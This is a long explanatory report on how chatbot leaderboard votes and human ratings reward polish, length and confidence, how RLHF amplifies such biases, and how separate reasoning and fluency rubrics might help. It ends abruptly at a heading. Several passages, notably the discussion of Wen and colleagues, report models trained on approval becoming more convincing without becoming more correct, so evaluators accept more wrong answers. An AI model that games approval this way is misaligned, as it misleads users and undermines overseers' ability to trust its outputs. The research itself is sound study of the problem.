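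Surge AI argues that voters often reward falsehoods. It reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, about *The Wizard of Oz*, the winning answer invented something that Dorothy says. The review is useful for illustrating the problem but is weak evidence of how common it is, because Surge AI sells a competing kind of evaluation and many of the disagreements may have been matters of taste. A 52% disagreement rate would also make the votes about as informative as coin tosses by Surge AI's standard.

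Arena's long-run record suggests that votes are more informative than that. The average score of the top five models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500, so the newer models would win well over 90% of votes against the earlier leaders. Models became far more capable over the same period, so the votes probably track real progress. Votes may be much less reliable for ranking two current models of similar ability, because a small advantage in style can decide the order.

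LMSYS acknowledged from the start that its analysis was observational and could not separate length from every kind of quality. It planned to address this with randomised trials of length and formatting. As of October 2026, the changelog lists many later statistical corrections but no such trial.

### Popularity and informed preference

The operators also defend the votes as a record of what people like. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that "it's not just what you say, but how you say it", and LMArena later described its goal as reflecting "the voices of the community as accurately as possible". On this view, style is part of the product. The uncorrected ranking may be more useful to someone choosing a chatbot for everyday letters, because they will read the answers in the chatbot's own style. The style-controlled ranking is more useful to a developer who plans to set the length and format of the answers.

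This defence works well for differences in taste, but less well when voters have misunderstood what they are choosing. A voter who prefers a confident answer because it seems correct might change their mind on learning that it is false. Arena's records don't show which votes were based on such mistakes and which on taste. A direct test would be to show voters a reliable check of both answers and let them vote again. The changed votes would show how much of a model's popularity depended on errors that people had missed.

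Arena has also tried to measure more than general popularity. In November 2025 it introduced a separate leaderboard for expert-level requests, which make up 5.5% of the total. People who can write such requests may be better at judging the answers, but Arena selects the requests by difficulty and doesn't test the voters' knowledge. In June 2026 it added a leaderboard for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out longer tasks. This leaderboard uses signs such as whether people download the resulting files, ask the agent to try again or correct its mistakes. These can expose a failure that polished prose would hide, if the user notices it. Someone who believes a wrong answer about pension rules, for example, has no reason to correct it or ask again.

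## What happens when models are trained on these ratings

Biased votes mislead people who read leaderboards, and training on those votes also changes the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used with GPT-3, the language model learns any preference for polish that the reward model learned from raters.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose raters choose the more polished of two equally sound answers 55% of the time. A model that matched their choices would write the polished version equally often, while one that maximised the predicted reward would write it every time.

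Developers limit this effect with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give the formula for the model that best balances reward against the penalty:

P_new(answer) = P_old(answer) × e^(r/β) / Z

Here P_old is the probability that the starting model writes the answer, r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If polish adds c to the reward, training multiplies the odds of the polished version by e^(c/β). If raters prefer the polished version 55% of the time, c is about 0.20. With a β of 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that wrote both versions equally often before training writes the polished one 88% of the time afterward. If raters prefer polish 64% of the time, the model writes the polished version 99.7% of the time.

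This is a theoretical end point, and real training may stop short of it. The formula also amplifies raters' preference for accuracy, which is one reason RLHF works. But it does so by multiplying the probability the model already gave each answer. A model that hasn't learned the pension contribution limit will rarely produce the right figure, however large the reward, but it can add headings to any answer.

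### Copying ChatGPT's style

One experiment showed that models acquired style much more easily than knowledge. Some developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by training open models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA. Their training data included about 50,000 conversations that people had shared online and 27,000 answers from a research collection.

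About 70 crowd raters then compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 new requests, without knowing which answer was which. They rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers also tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that Wikipedia can answer. ChatGPT scored 31, and the LLaMA models scored as follows:

| Training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
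|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's answers to varied requests | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 factual questions and answers generated by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

General imitation of ChatGPT therefore lowered factual scores, and only training on similar questions raised them. But the style became almost indistinguishable from ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT used a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the imitation model trained on the most data and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's.

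The crowd raters were responding partly to a real improvement, because the original models often failed to follow instructions and imitation largely fixed that. The fall in factual scores may also exaggerate the loss of knowledge, because the test required an exact match with a reference answer, and a correct but chatty reply can fail to match. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a mismatch between conversational training and the tests. They did not count the errors in the answers the crowd rated, so the study doesn't show how many of the winning answers were wrong.

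These models weren't trained on ratings either. The experiment shows that a model can get much more approval without gaining knowledge, which makes approval a risky training target, but it doesn't show that training on approval leads to this result.

### How much of the reward was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied RLHF to a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, using three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people had compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the preferences came from upvotes on technical question-and-answer sites. RLCD involved no raters. A language model had written one answer when told to be helpful and another when told to be unhelpful, and the first counted as preferred.

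Training made answers longer in all three cases. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band:

share not due to length = Σ (n_b / N) × (after_b − before_b) / total gain

where n_b is the number of answers in band b, N is the total number of answers, and "before" and "after" are the average rewards in that band. If training had only made answers longer, the rewards within each band would not change and the share would be zero.

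They also trained models without a reward model, scoring each answer only by how close it came to a target length. The last two columns of the table show how often each trained model's answers beat the starting model's.

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins with the usual reward | Wins with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
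| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, the only dataset with human ratings of this kind, practically all the gain in reward came from length, and only 2% came from other changes. The 2% figure is unreliable because few answers before training were as long as those after it, so there were few answers of similar length to compare. When a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model kept answers to about 120 tokens, the share of the gain not due to length rose to 15%.

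Language models rather than people judged the comparisons, and they may favour length themselves, but that cannot fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. Answers from the model trained on length alone were shorter, averaging 118 tokens, but won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive. If so, some of the added length improved the answers.

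The raters had only a modest preference for length. Always choosing the longer answer would match 55.7% of the WebGPT choices. Yet among answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. A reward model can be accurate and still show this contrast, because a correlation measures how consistently two things go together, not how large the effect is. If raters chose at random apart from a slight preference for length, an accurate reward model would give scores that followed length perfectly. Because those scores would consistently favor longer answers, training on them would turn the slight preference into much longer answers.

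There is better evidence that the reward model relied too much on length. It agreed with only 61.5% of the raters' choices on new examples, and most of its confident mistakes favoured the longer answer. Discarding comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often removed the link with length on WebGPT, but agreement fell to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. On Stack, however, the same treatment produced a model that wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 257 after ordinary RLHF, and beat the ordinary version 57% of the time. So reward models can learn more than length if the preferences contain something else that is easy enough to learn.

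### More approval without more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes models more correct or only more convincing. They needed tasks with known answers, so they used questions about long passages, each with two possible answers, and programming problems with a full set of automatic tests. For the reading questions, the model had to choose an answer and argue for it.

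The researchers trained models with three rewards. For the reading questions, one reward model learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and another from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded the model when its programs passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as evaluators agreed with one another (0.63).

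New evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For reading, 35 native English speakers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code. A correct judgment earned them more money. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, but approval rose:

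| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than a coin toss. Carelessness is unlikely to explain it, because the researchers had already dismissed evaluators who did badly in practice rounds, and those who stayed spent at least as long on the later outputs. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of individual evaluators, depending on the task and reward.

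In a further test, the researchers rewarded models only for being correct. The models became more accurate, and the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong outputs rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. The problem was therefore probably caused by the imperfect rewards rather than by reinforcement learning in general.

The study design limits what Wen and colleagues can conclude. They tested only two kinds of task, asked evaluators to judge answers as right or wrong, and did not compare evaluators of different ability. They also did not separate style from the content of the arguments, so the results concern approval in general rather than polish specifically.

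Chandna, Fluri and Carroll made a more serious criticism in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they couldn't check whether an answer was true. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage. According to the full post on ICLR Blogposts, this left out information needed to answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. About a third of the programming problems were also incomplete. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by becoming more convincing.

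The critics then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, using the whole passage and a newer Llama model that could handle the longer text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the other two training runs or the human evaluation, so nobody knows how evaluators would have judged the more accurate model.

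The original researchers said they deliberately limited the information because real evaluators often can't check everything. That is true of some rating work, but their study did not mention the missing text and presented its training as standard practice. Its evaluators did accept more wrong outputs after the model was trained. It remains doubtful whether the same would happen with a model that had a fair chance of learning to be right.

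### Planting a bias and trying to remove it

It is easier to show that training absorbs a bias from ratings when the exact size of the bias is known, so in September 2026 Ferrara and colleagues created biased ratings themselves. They added a signature to the end of each answer in a public dataset, using names that suggested a woman or a man, and a Black or a white person. Sixty simulated raters then voted, with a built-in preference for some names. A name isn't style in the usual sense, but it is useful for this test because it is unrelated to the quality of an answer.

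Researchers trained two models on the votes with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model to the choices without a separate reward model. Before training, the models used each group of names about equally often, but afterwards they used the favoured names almost every time.

| Model and names | Before | After DPO | After the corrected method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, women's names | 50% | 96% | 55% |
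| 0.5 billion parameters, Black-associated names | 52% | 99% | 61% |
| 8 billion parameters, women's names | 47% | 97% | 49% |
| 8 billion parameters, Black-associated names | 52% | 99% | 56% |

Training strongly amplified the simulated raters' preference for Black-associated names. When two answers differed only in the name, the Black-associated name won only about 67% of the votes, because one group of raters leaned against these names. Training raised that to 99%.

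The corrected method, bias-adjusted DPO or BA-DPO, applies the idea behind Arena's style control during training. It models the chance that rater k prefers answer A as

P_k(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + θ_k(δ_A − δ_B)))

where δ is 1 if an answer has the suspect feature and 0 if it doesn't, and θ_k is the rater's bias towards that feature. When a vote goes the way the bias would predict, the model learns less from it. When a vote goes against the bias, the model learns more.

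BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift. The conditions were nearly ideal, however, because the simulated raters voted according to the same equation that the method uses to correct them, and the researchers specified which feature to look for.

The next experiment used 30,847 judgments from real raters, the 227 people in MultiPref. When one answer was at least one and a half times as long as the other, raters preferred the longer one about 73% of the time. DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers from 289 tokens to 385 and the larger model's from 310 to 378. BA-DPO removed about half of this increase. Unlike in the experiment with names, there is no correct amount to remove, since some of the extra length may have been useful.

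Raters favoured markdown about as strongly as length, but DPO hardly changed how often the models used it. In the smaller model, the rate went from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between training runs. A bias in the votes therefore doesn't always noticeably change a model's answers. The starting models may explain part of this, because they had already learned from the answers that most raters chose. The experiment measured only the change DPO made beyond that earlier training.

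Correcting one feature can also make another worse. An older method that penalises length, used at its published strength, cut answers to 138 tokens but raised the markdown rate to 70%. The model had apparently learned to get high ratings by using markdown, which the correction did not cover.

### Why the source of a habit is hard to find

Commercial models go through several kinds of training, and the combined effect on style is large. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had only learned to predict text with finished versions of the same models. Both versions continued the same human-written openings of news articles, stories, essays, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. The researchers kept only continuations of about the same length as the human original.

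Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 9.2% of the continuations from the unfinished models and 98.5% of those from the finished ones. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 2.9% and 84.5%. Text from the finished models also shared fewer long word sequences with a large collection of text published before 2023. So the recognisable "AI style" comes mostly from training done after a model has learned to predict text.

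That later training can include imitating example answers as well as learning from ratings. Anand and colleagues did not test these stages separately or ask whether people liked the resulting style. The models may have learned it because human raters rewarded it, but they could equally have copied it from the examples, as the imitations of ChatGPT did. Hosking and colleagues' comparison of Llama 2 with Command, which suggested that RLHF may make models more assertive, has the same weakness.

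The reward model can add biases that raters don't have. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them among the best available, on school mathematics problems. Each model compared a wrong answer with a correct one, which was either short (about 170 words) or wordy (about 480). An older model was much better at picking the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer ones were worse at picking it when it was wordy, so in effect they penalised length. Their developers had chosen the training data to remove the usual preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected. A language model trained with such a reward model could become terse even if every rater liked long answers. However, reward models often still favour longer answers, according to *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee).

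All five reward models were biased towards confidence. They usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure". Fein and colleagues reduced this bias and the length bias by finding the pattern of internal activity associated with each and subtracting it. The same method worked poorly for sycophancy and for a tendency to favour the writing style of particular language models. People showed a similar bias towards confidence in experiments, but that doesn't prove the reward models learned it from people.

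The training method also matters. The RLCD dataset had no human raters, yet RLHF on it still made answers longer. Its preferred answers tended to be longer, but even after the researchers balanced the data, the reward model's scores remained closely tied to length (a correlation of 0.62, down from 0.67). In MultiPref, the same training method amplified equally strong preferences for length and formatting to very different degrees.

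Ferrara and colleagues prove mathematically that even a perfect reward model and training method would leave one ambiguity. If every rater favours long answers by the same amount, long answers may really be better by that amount, or they may be no better and all the raters biased. The votes would be the same in both cases, so collecting more of them from the same people can't show which is true. Votes can show that one rater favours length more than another, but not how much of the shared preference is a mistake. BA-DPO handles this by keeping the starting model's habits unless the developer sets a different target. The researchers suggest estimating the shared bias from a small set of judgments by people known to be free of it, which requires a way to identify them.

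## Rubrics that score reasoning and fluency separately: how they are meant to work

With a rubric, or set of written scoring instructions, raters score dimensions such as reasoning and fluency separately instead of giving one overall verdict. This changes what people record, whereas style control and BA-DPO correct for style after people have voted. Machine translation researchers have used separate scores since the 1960s, because a translation can read well and still get the meaning wrong.

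### Adequacy and fluency in machine translation

ALPAC (1966), the report of a committee that assessed machine translation in the United States, treated intelligibility and fidelity as independent in principle. The committee funded *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (Carroll, 1966), which compared three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book on cybernetics. Raters scored single sentences for intelligibility on a nine-point scale that described each level. To judge fidelity, they read the translation first, then the original or a careful English version of it, and scored how much the second text added or corrected. A translation got the worst score if the original completely reversed its meaning. The intelligibility and fidelity scores were still highly correlated.

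Later researchers called the dimensions adequacy (how much of the meaning the translation conveys) and fluency (how natural and grammatical it is). In 2006, judges for the annual competition run by the translation workshop WMT scored both from 1 to 5. Koehn and Monz (2006), in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, report that the judges received only a short label for each level, such as "little meaning" or "non-native English". Almost all of them found it hard to score consistently, and each judge's average adequacy score fell between 2.56 and 4.13.

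Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found that judges agreed little better than chance, with a kappa of 0.25 for fluency and 0.23 for adequacy. The competing systems also ranked in a similar order on both scales, with correlations between 0.71 and 1.00. The researchers concluded that people "have a hard time separating these two aspects of translation". In 2008 WMT switched to ranking whole translations, and in 2017 it switched to scores focused on adequacy.

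Correlations like these are hard to interpret. *A Human Evaluation of AMR-to-English Generation Systems* (2020), which tested programs that turn formal representations of meaning into sentences, found a correlation of 0.58 between fluency and adequacy and took it as evidence that raters could tell them apart. Thorndike found the same correlation between intelligence and leadership but took it as evidence of a halo effect. Either interpretation can be right, depending on how closely the two qualities are actually related.

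Cases where the scores diverge are more informative. In *Length-Adaptive Decoding for Masked Diffusion Machine Translation* (2026), three annotators each scored the same 100 sentences per translation direction. In one comparison, each annotator's scores showed a significant difference in adequacy but not in fluency, which would be unlikely if they had based both scores on one general impression.

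### Marking errors instead of giving scores

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used a more detailed method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Professional translators highlight each error in the text and label its category, such as accuracy or fluency, and its severity. A formula then turns the labels into a penalty:

penalty = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × minor punctuation errors

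A sentence with one serious mistranslation and two awkward phrases gets 7 points. One too garbled to analyse gets 25, the maximum.

The formula penalises fluency and accuracy errors equally when they are equally severe, except for minor punctuation errors. But fluency errors are rarely severe. In the English-to-German translations, the professionals rated 24% of accuracy errors as major, compared with 2% of fluency errors, so accuracy largely determined the ranking.

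That ranking differed greatly from WMT's original one. For example, a deliberately free German paraphrase of a human translation came last of ten in the original ratings but third under MQM, ahead of every machine translation. But a separate group of professionals who only scored the translations from 0 to 6 also put it third, and their rankings mostly agreed with MQM. The raters' expertise may explain more of the change than the error marking does.

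These methods are harder to apply to AI answers. A translation rater can compare the text with the original, but someone rating an argument about pension policy has no original to check. In 2023 Wu and Aji proposed a similar separation for AI answers. Judges pick the better of two answers separately for accuracy, helpfulness and language, and each dimension has its own Elo ranking.

### Three ways a rubric might help

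A rubric can direct attention to reasoning, because raters who have to score it must form some opinion of it. If they only had to give an overall verdict, they could stop as soon as they had a favourite. Judging the reasoning takes extra time. *Evaluation of Machine Translation* (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993) describes a test for the US defence research agency DARPA in which raters needed 11 minutes per passage to judge adequacy but only 4 to judge fluency. Extra attention won't help a rater who lacks the knowledge to recognise a mistake, and a hurried rater can still score the reasoning from a general impression.

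A separate fluency score also lets raters reward prose they enjoyed without raising the reasoning score. This works only if they recognize that they liked the prose, which a halo effect can prevent. Asking about fluency might even make them more aware of style.

Finally, separate scores let a developer, rather than each rater, decide how much weight to give reasoning and fluency. The developer can apply the same weights to all answers and change them later without collecting new ratings. But no choice of weights can remove the influence of style from the reasoning score itself. Some evaluations also still leave the weighting to raters. *Length-Adaptive Decoding for Masked Diffusion Machine Translation*, for instance, tells annotators to choose "the more competent overall translation" when adequacy and fluency conflict, which requires a holistic judgment.

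A rubric's stated weights may also differ from how much each score actually affects the ranking. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) point out that when two scores are added together, the one that varies more has more influence on the ranking. In five sets of MQM results they examined, adequacy and fluency ranked 26% to 33% of system pairs in opposite orders. The systems' adequacy scores had about three times the variance of their fluency scores. The overall ranking agreed with the adequacy ranking for 96% of pairs and with the fluency ranking for 76%.

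The same effect could favour fluency in ratings of AI answers. Suppose unsure raters give almost every answer a 3 for reasoning, and the standard deviation is only 0.25 for reasoning scores but 1 for fluency scores. If reasoning has a weight of 0.8 and fluency 0.2, the weighted scores for each have a standard deviation of 0.2, so both influence the total equally. Rescaling the scores to the same spread would restore the intended weights, but would also magnify random differences between the reasoning scores.

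### A worked example

Suppose a polished answer deserves 2 out of 5 for reasoning and 5 for fluency, and a sound one deserves 4 and 2.

| How the total is calculated | Polished answer | Sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate scores, equal weights | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Accurate scores, 0.8 for reasoning and 0.2 for fluency | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| The same weights, with a halo effect of half a point | 3.4 | 3.2 |
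| Reasoning score alone, with the same halo effect | 3.0 | 3.5 |

In the first row, the polished answer wins even though the raters have made no mistake. The two scores have equal weight, and the polished answer's three-point lead in fluency is larger than the sound answer's two-point lead in reasoning. The sound answer wins only if reasoning has a weight above 0.6, as it does in the second row.

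The third row assumes that fluency affects the reasoning score:

recorded reasoning = true reasoning + h × (fluency − 3)

Here h is the number of points by which the reasoning score shifts for each point of fluency above or below 3. If h is 0.5, the polished answer's reasoning score rises from 2 to 3 and the sound one's falls from 4 to 3.5. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the totals are

polished answer = 2.6 + 1.6h

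sound answer = 3.6 − 0.8h

The two answers tie when h is about 0.42, and above that the polished answer wins. Fluency now counts both directly and through the reasoning score, so when h is 0.5, its total weight is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, three times the stated weight.

Leaving fluency out of the total makes the ranking more robust, but the reasoning scores remain as biased as before. The totals are then 2 + 2h and 4 − h, so the order doesn't flip until h reaches about 0.67. If h is 0.7, the polished answer wins by 3.4 to 3.3 on a score that is meant to measure only reasoning.

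A fluency score can still help correct the bias. A developer who knows that h is 0.5 can subtract half a point from the reasoning score for each point of fluency above 3, and add half a point for each point below. This recovers the true scores of 2 and 4. But estimating h requires an experiment that varies fluency while keeping the reasoning fixed, and fluency scores that are unaffected by the quality of the reasoning.

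### Choosing who rates and what to ask first

Having different people score reasoning and fluency might reduce the halo effect, in which good prose raises the score for reasoning. *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025) went partway by putting fluency and adequacy in separate surveys. With separate raters, nobody scores the reasoning just after praising the prose, and the fluency rater doesn't need to check the argument. But the person judging the reasoning still has to read the prose, so some halo effect could remain. To reduce it further, researchers could first rewrite every answer in the same plain style, though this might change what an answer claims.

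If one person scores both, the order of the questions may matter. IWSLT, a spoken-language translation competition mentioned by Koehn and Monz, asked about fluency first, with the original text hidden, and then about adequacy. This keeps a rater's knowledge of translation errors out of the fluency score, but it also means the rater judges meaning just after thinking about style. In the DARPA test, nine raters judged adequacy first and fluency in a second pass. That order seems safer if the main concern is that style will influence the reasoning score, but neither evaluation compared the two orders.

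### Describing what each score means

Clear descriptions can specify what raters should ignore. *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) used short labels much like WMT's, but also told raters not to penalise bad language when judging adequacy. It warned them about sentences that are almost correct but contain a crucial mistake, such as "convicted" instead of "acquitted". A reasoning rubric could include similar warnings about missing premises and overstated conclusions.

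Score descriptions can also combine dimensions that a rubric is meant to separate. The 0-to-6 scale that Freitag and colleagues tested reserves its top score for perfect meaning and correct grammar, so a translation with perfect meaning and bad grammar has no obvious score. A rubric that requires "a clear and convincing argument" for full marks in reasoning would have the same flaw, because clear writing would raise the reasoning score.

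Raters may disagree even when a rubric describes each score level. *CoPiT* (2026) evaluated translations from Mongolian and found much lower agreement on fluency for English (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.26) than for Russian (0.64). The test used only 12 sentences, so these figures are rough.

### Checklists written by specialists

A checklist replaces a broad score with specific yes-or-no questions. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might ask whether the answer tells the person to call an ambulance. Writing that item takes a specialist's judgment, but a rater without medical training can check it, and good prose is unlikely to change the result. HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical chatbots, uses this approach. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it has 5,000 conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop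 it.

The total score can still be misleading. The leading models' average scores on HealthBench doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. If every item counts equally, nine minor points can outweigh a failure to recommend an ambulance. Checklist writers therefore have to weight the items or make some compulsory.

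Broad yes-or-no questions also distinguish between answers less well than graded scores do. White and colleagues compared yes/no, three-point and five-point scales by dividing the variation between translation systems by the variation within each one. For adequacy, this ratio was 4.14 on the five-point scale, 1.33 on the three-point scale and lower still for yes/no. A long list of specific questions can recover some of the lost detail, but whoever writes it needs to know in advance what a good answer should contain. This is difficult for an open argument with several defensible conclusions.

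Marking errors, as in MQM, doesn't require such a list. It also makes raters point to the problem, which could discourage vague penalties for an unfamiliar style. But raters can't mark errors they miss because an answer sounds confident. Even trained professionals apply the categories differently. For Chinese-to-English translation, the strictest of Freitag and colleagues' six raters gave more than three times as many penalty points for fluency as the most lenient.

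Error counts also reverse the usual advantage of length, because a longer answer has more room for mistakes. Freitag and colleagues limited this effect by having raters mark at most five errors per segment, usually a sentence. The same limit on a whole AI answer would hide the difference between five errors and fifteen.

### Rubrik's Cube: a rubric for explanations

In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) evaluated explanations written by people and language models with a series of yes-or-no judgments. Each explanation justified an answer to a multiple-choice question about common sense, logical fallacies, reading comprehension or an essay's grade. Three of the rubric's eight dimensions cover language (grammar, word choice and cohesion), and five cover content (conciseness, appropriateness, coherence, plausibility and clarity of stance).

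Raters work through three levels. A commentary states a choice and gives a reason, a justification adds evidence, and an argument also tries to persuade. At each level, raters check that the required parts are present, then that they are good enough, and stop at the first failure. A commentary must pass all three language dimensions, along with conciseness, appropriateness and coherence, before raters consider its evidence.

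Two expert raters and GPT-4o assessed 920 explanations. The two experts agreed closely, at 0.86 for the type of explanation and 0.88 for the detailed judgments. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues designed this measure of agreement for the rubric's levels, so the figures can't be compared with the kappas from translation. The raters judged few explanations bad. Almost all of the language models' bad commentaries failed for lack of conciseness (97% for open models and 99% for closed ones). People's bad explanations mostly failed on coherence.

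This rubric doesn't reward length for its own sake, but its penalty for wordiness can decide the rating. In one example, someone tries to make Luke eat sheep's brains by mentioning starving children. One explanation correctly identifies this as an appeal to emotion instead of a logical argument, but it is rated bad because it repeats details from the question. The explanation rated good says only that the reason is subjective and has nothing to do with Luke's tastes or any benefit to him. The explanation rated bad arguably has better reasoning.

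Galvan-Sosa and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric doesn't directly assess reasoning and that a poor explanation may reflect poor communication. They also kept explanations for wrong answers. On three of the four tasks, wrong answers tended to come with a simple commentary and correct ones with a justification, so the type of explanation partly indicated whether the answer was right. But on the fallacy task, the language models tended to write full arguments, the rubric's highest type, when their answer was wrong.

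## Do crowd raters keep the dimensions apart?

Separate scores for reasoning and fluency are useful only if raters can judge each quality on its own. Crowd raters may miss a fault, so none of their scores reflect it, or they may notice one and let it lower their scores for other qualities too.

### Accuracy scores that missed major errors

Wu and Aji's crowd raters overlooked factual errors even when judging accuracy alone. When they scored accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, correct answers of about 50 words got an Elo rating of 963 for accuracy, and answers of the same length with several major factual errors got 955. That gap predicts a score of about 0.51 for the correct answer in a direct comparison, barely above the 0.5 that equal ratings would predict.

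The experts did tell the two kinds of answer apart. GPT-4, used as a judge, also penalised factual errors more reliably when it scored accuracy separately. Wu and Aji concluded that scoring each dimension separately significantly improved GPT-4's evaluations but not the crowd's.

The near-tie helps to explain why major errors lowered the crowd's holistic ratings so little. A rater giving an overall verdict might notice an invented fact and decide that it hardly matters, but one who notices it while scoring accuracy has no such reason to ignore it. The crowd raters therefore probably missed most of the errors or didn't look for them, and asking about accuracy separately cannot fix that. The near-tie doesn't show that good prose raised the accuracy scores, because both kinds of answer were short and fluent.

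GPT-4 had an unusual advantage because it had written the errors itself on request and probably knew enough to recognise them. Its improvement suggests that a separate accuracy score helps a judge who can find errors but gives them too little weight.

### Right answers to the wrong question

Hosking and colleagues found that a fault in one quality can affect scores for another. The evidence came from a test they had included to catch careless raters. Crowd raters saw a request with two answers from the same model, one written for that request and the other for a different one. Someone who asked how to prune roses, for example, might get instructions for descaling a kettle. Those instructions don't help with roses, but they are as accurate and internally consistent as they were under the original request.

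The raters correctly marked the mismatched answers as irrelevant and inconsistent with the request, and saw no more repetition, refusals or formatting errors in them, which was also correct. But they marked these answers more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the request.

The scale and the raters' effort probably don't explain this. Each question asked only whether an error was present, so a rater with a vaguely bad impression could mark an answer down only by recording a specific error. The raters were also paying attention, since they rated the mismatched answer below its rival more than 97% of the time. Hosking and colleagues had told them to judge each type of error separately, and had explained that correct but irrelevant information should pass the checks for factual errors and contradictions.

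The researchers suspect that raters quickly form an opinion of an answer and, if they dislike it, consider it more likely to contain errors. They suggest that precise instructions, several examples and a trained group of raters could partly prevent this. Their own instructions were already fairly precise, so examples and training seem more promising than further warnings.

Some of the factual marks may reflect misunderstandings rather than the effect of a bad first impression. Many of the requests asked for product descriptions. If a request was about a toaster, a rater might have marked "this kettle holds 1.7 litres" as false even if it was true of the kettle it was written for. Some raters may also have confused answers that contradict the request, which had their own category, with answers that contradict themselves. Even so, the scores would mix qualities that the researchers wanted to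 separate.

The test also concerned relevance, not polish. It shows that crowd raters' judgments of one quality can affect their judgments of another. The researchers' experiment with confident and cautious answers showed that tone can similarly affect ratings of factual accuracy.

The raters agreed fairly well with one another (0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors), but most of them could still be making the same mistake.

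### How a checklist changes the overall score

Checking for particular errors also influenced the overall score raters gave afterwards. Hosking and colleagues compared these scores with those of other raters who had never seen the list of errors. In almost every case, the overall scores correlated more closely with the marked errors when the same people had done both tasks.

The average scores changed little, but two leading models swapped places. Falcon 40B led MPT 30B by 3.79 to 3.76 on the 5-point scale without the checklist, but MPT led by 3.77 to 3.66 with it. Raters had marked 6.9% of Falcon's outputs as containing irrelevant material and 8.1% as inconsistent with the request, compared with 2.2% and 3.1% for MPT. The checklist may have drawn raters' attention to faults they would otherwise have ignored. But they had marked slightly fewer factual errors in Falcon's outputs, so accuracy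 alone doesn't explain the new order. With only 180 outputs from each model, the swap could also be due to chance.

When the same person scores each dimension separately and then gives an overall score, the overall score isn't an independent check on the others. They may agree only because the rater is being consistent.

### What the HelpSteer scores have in common

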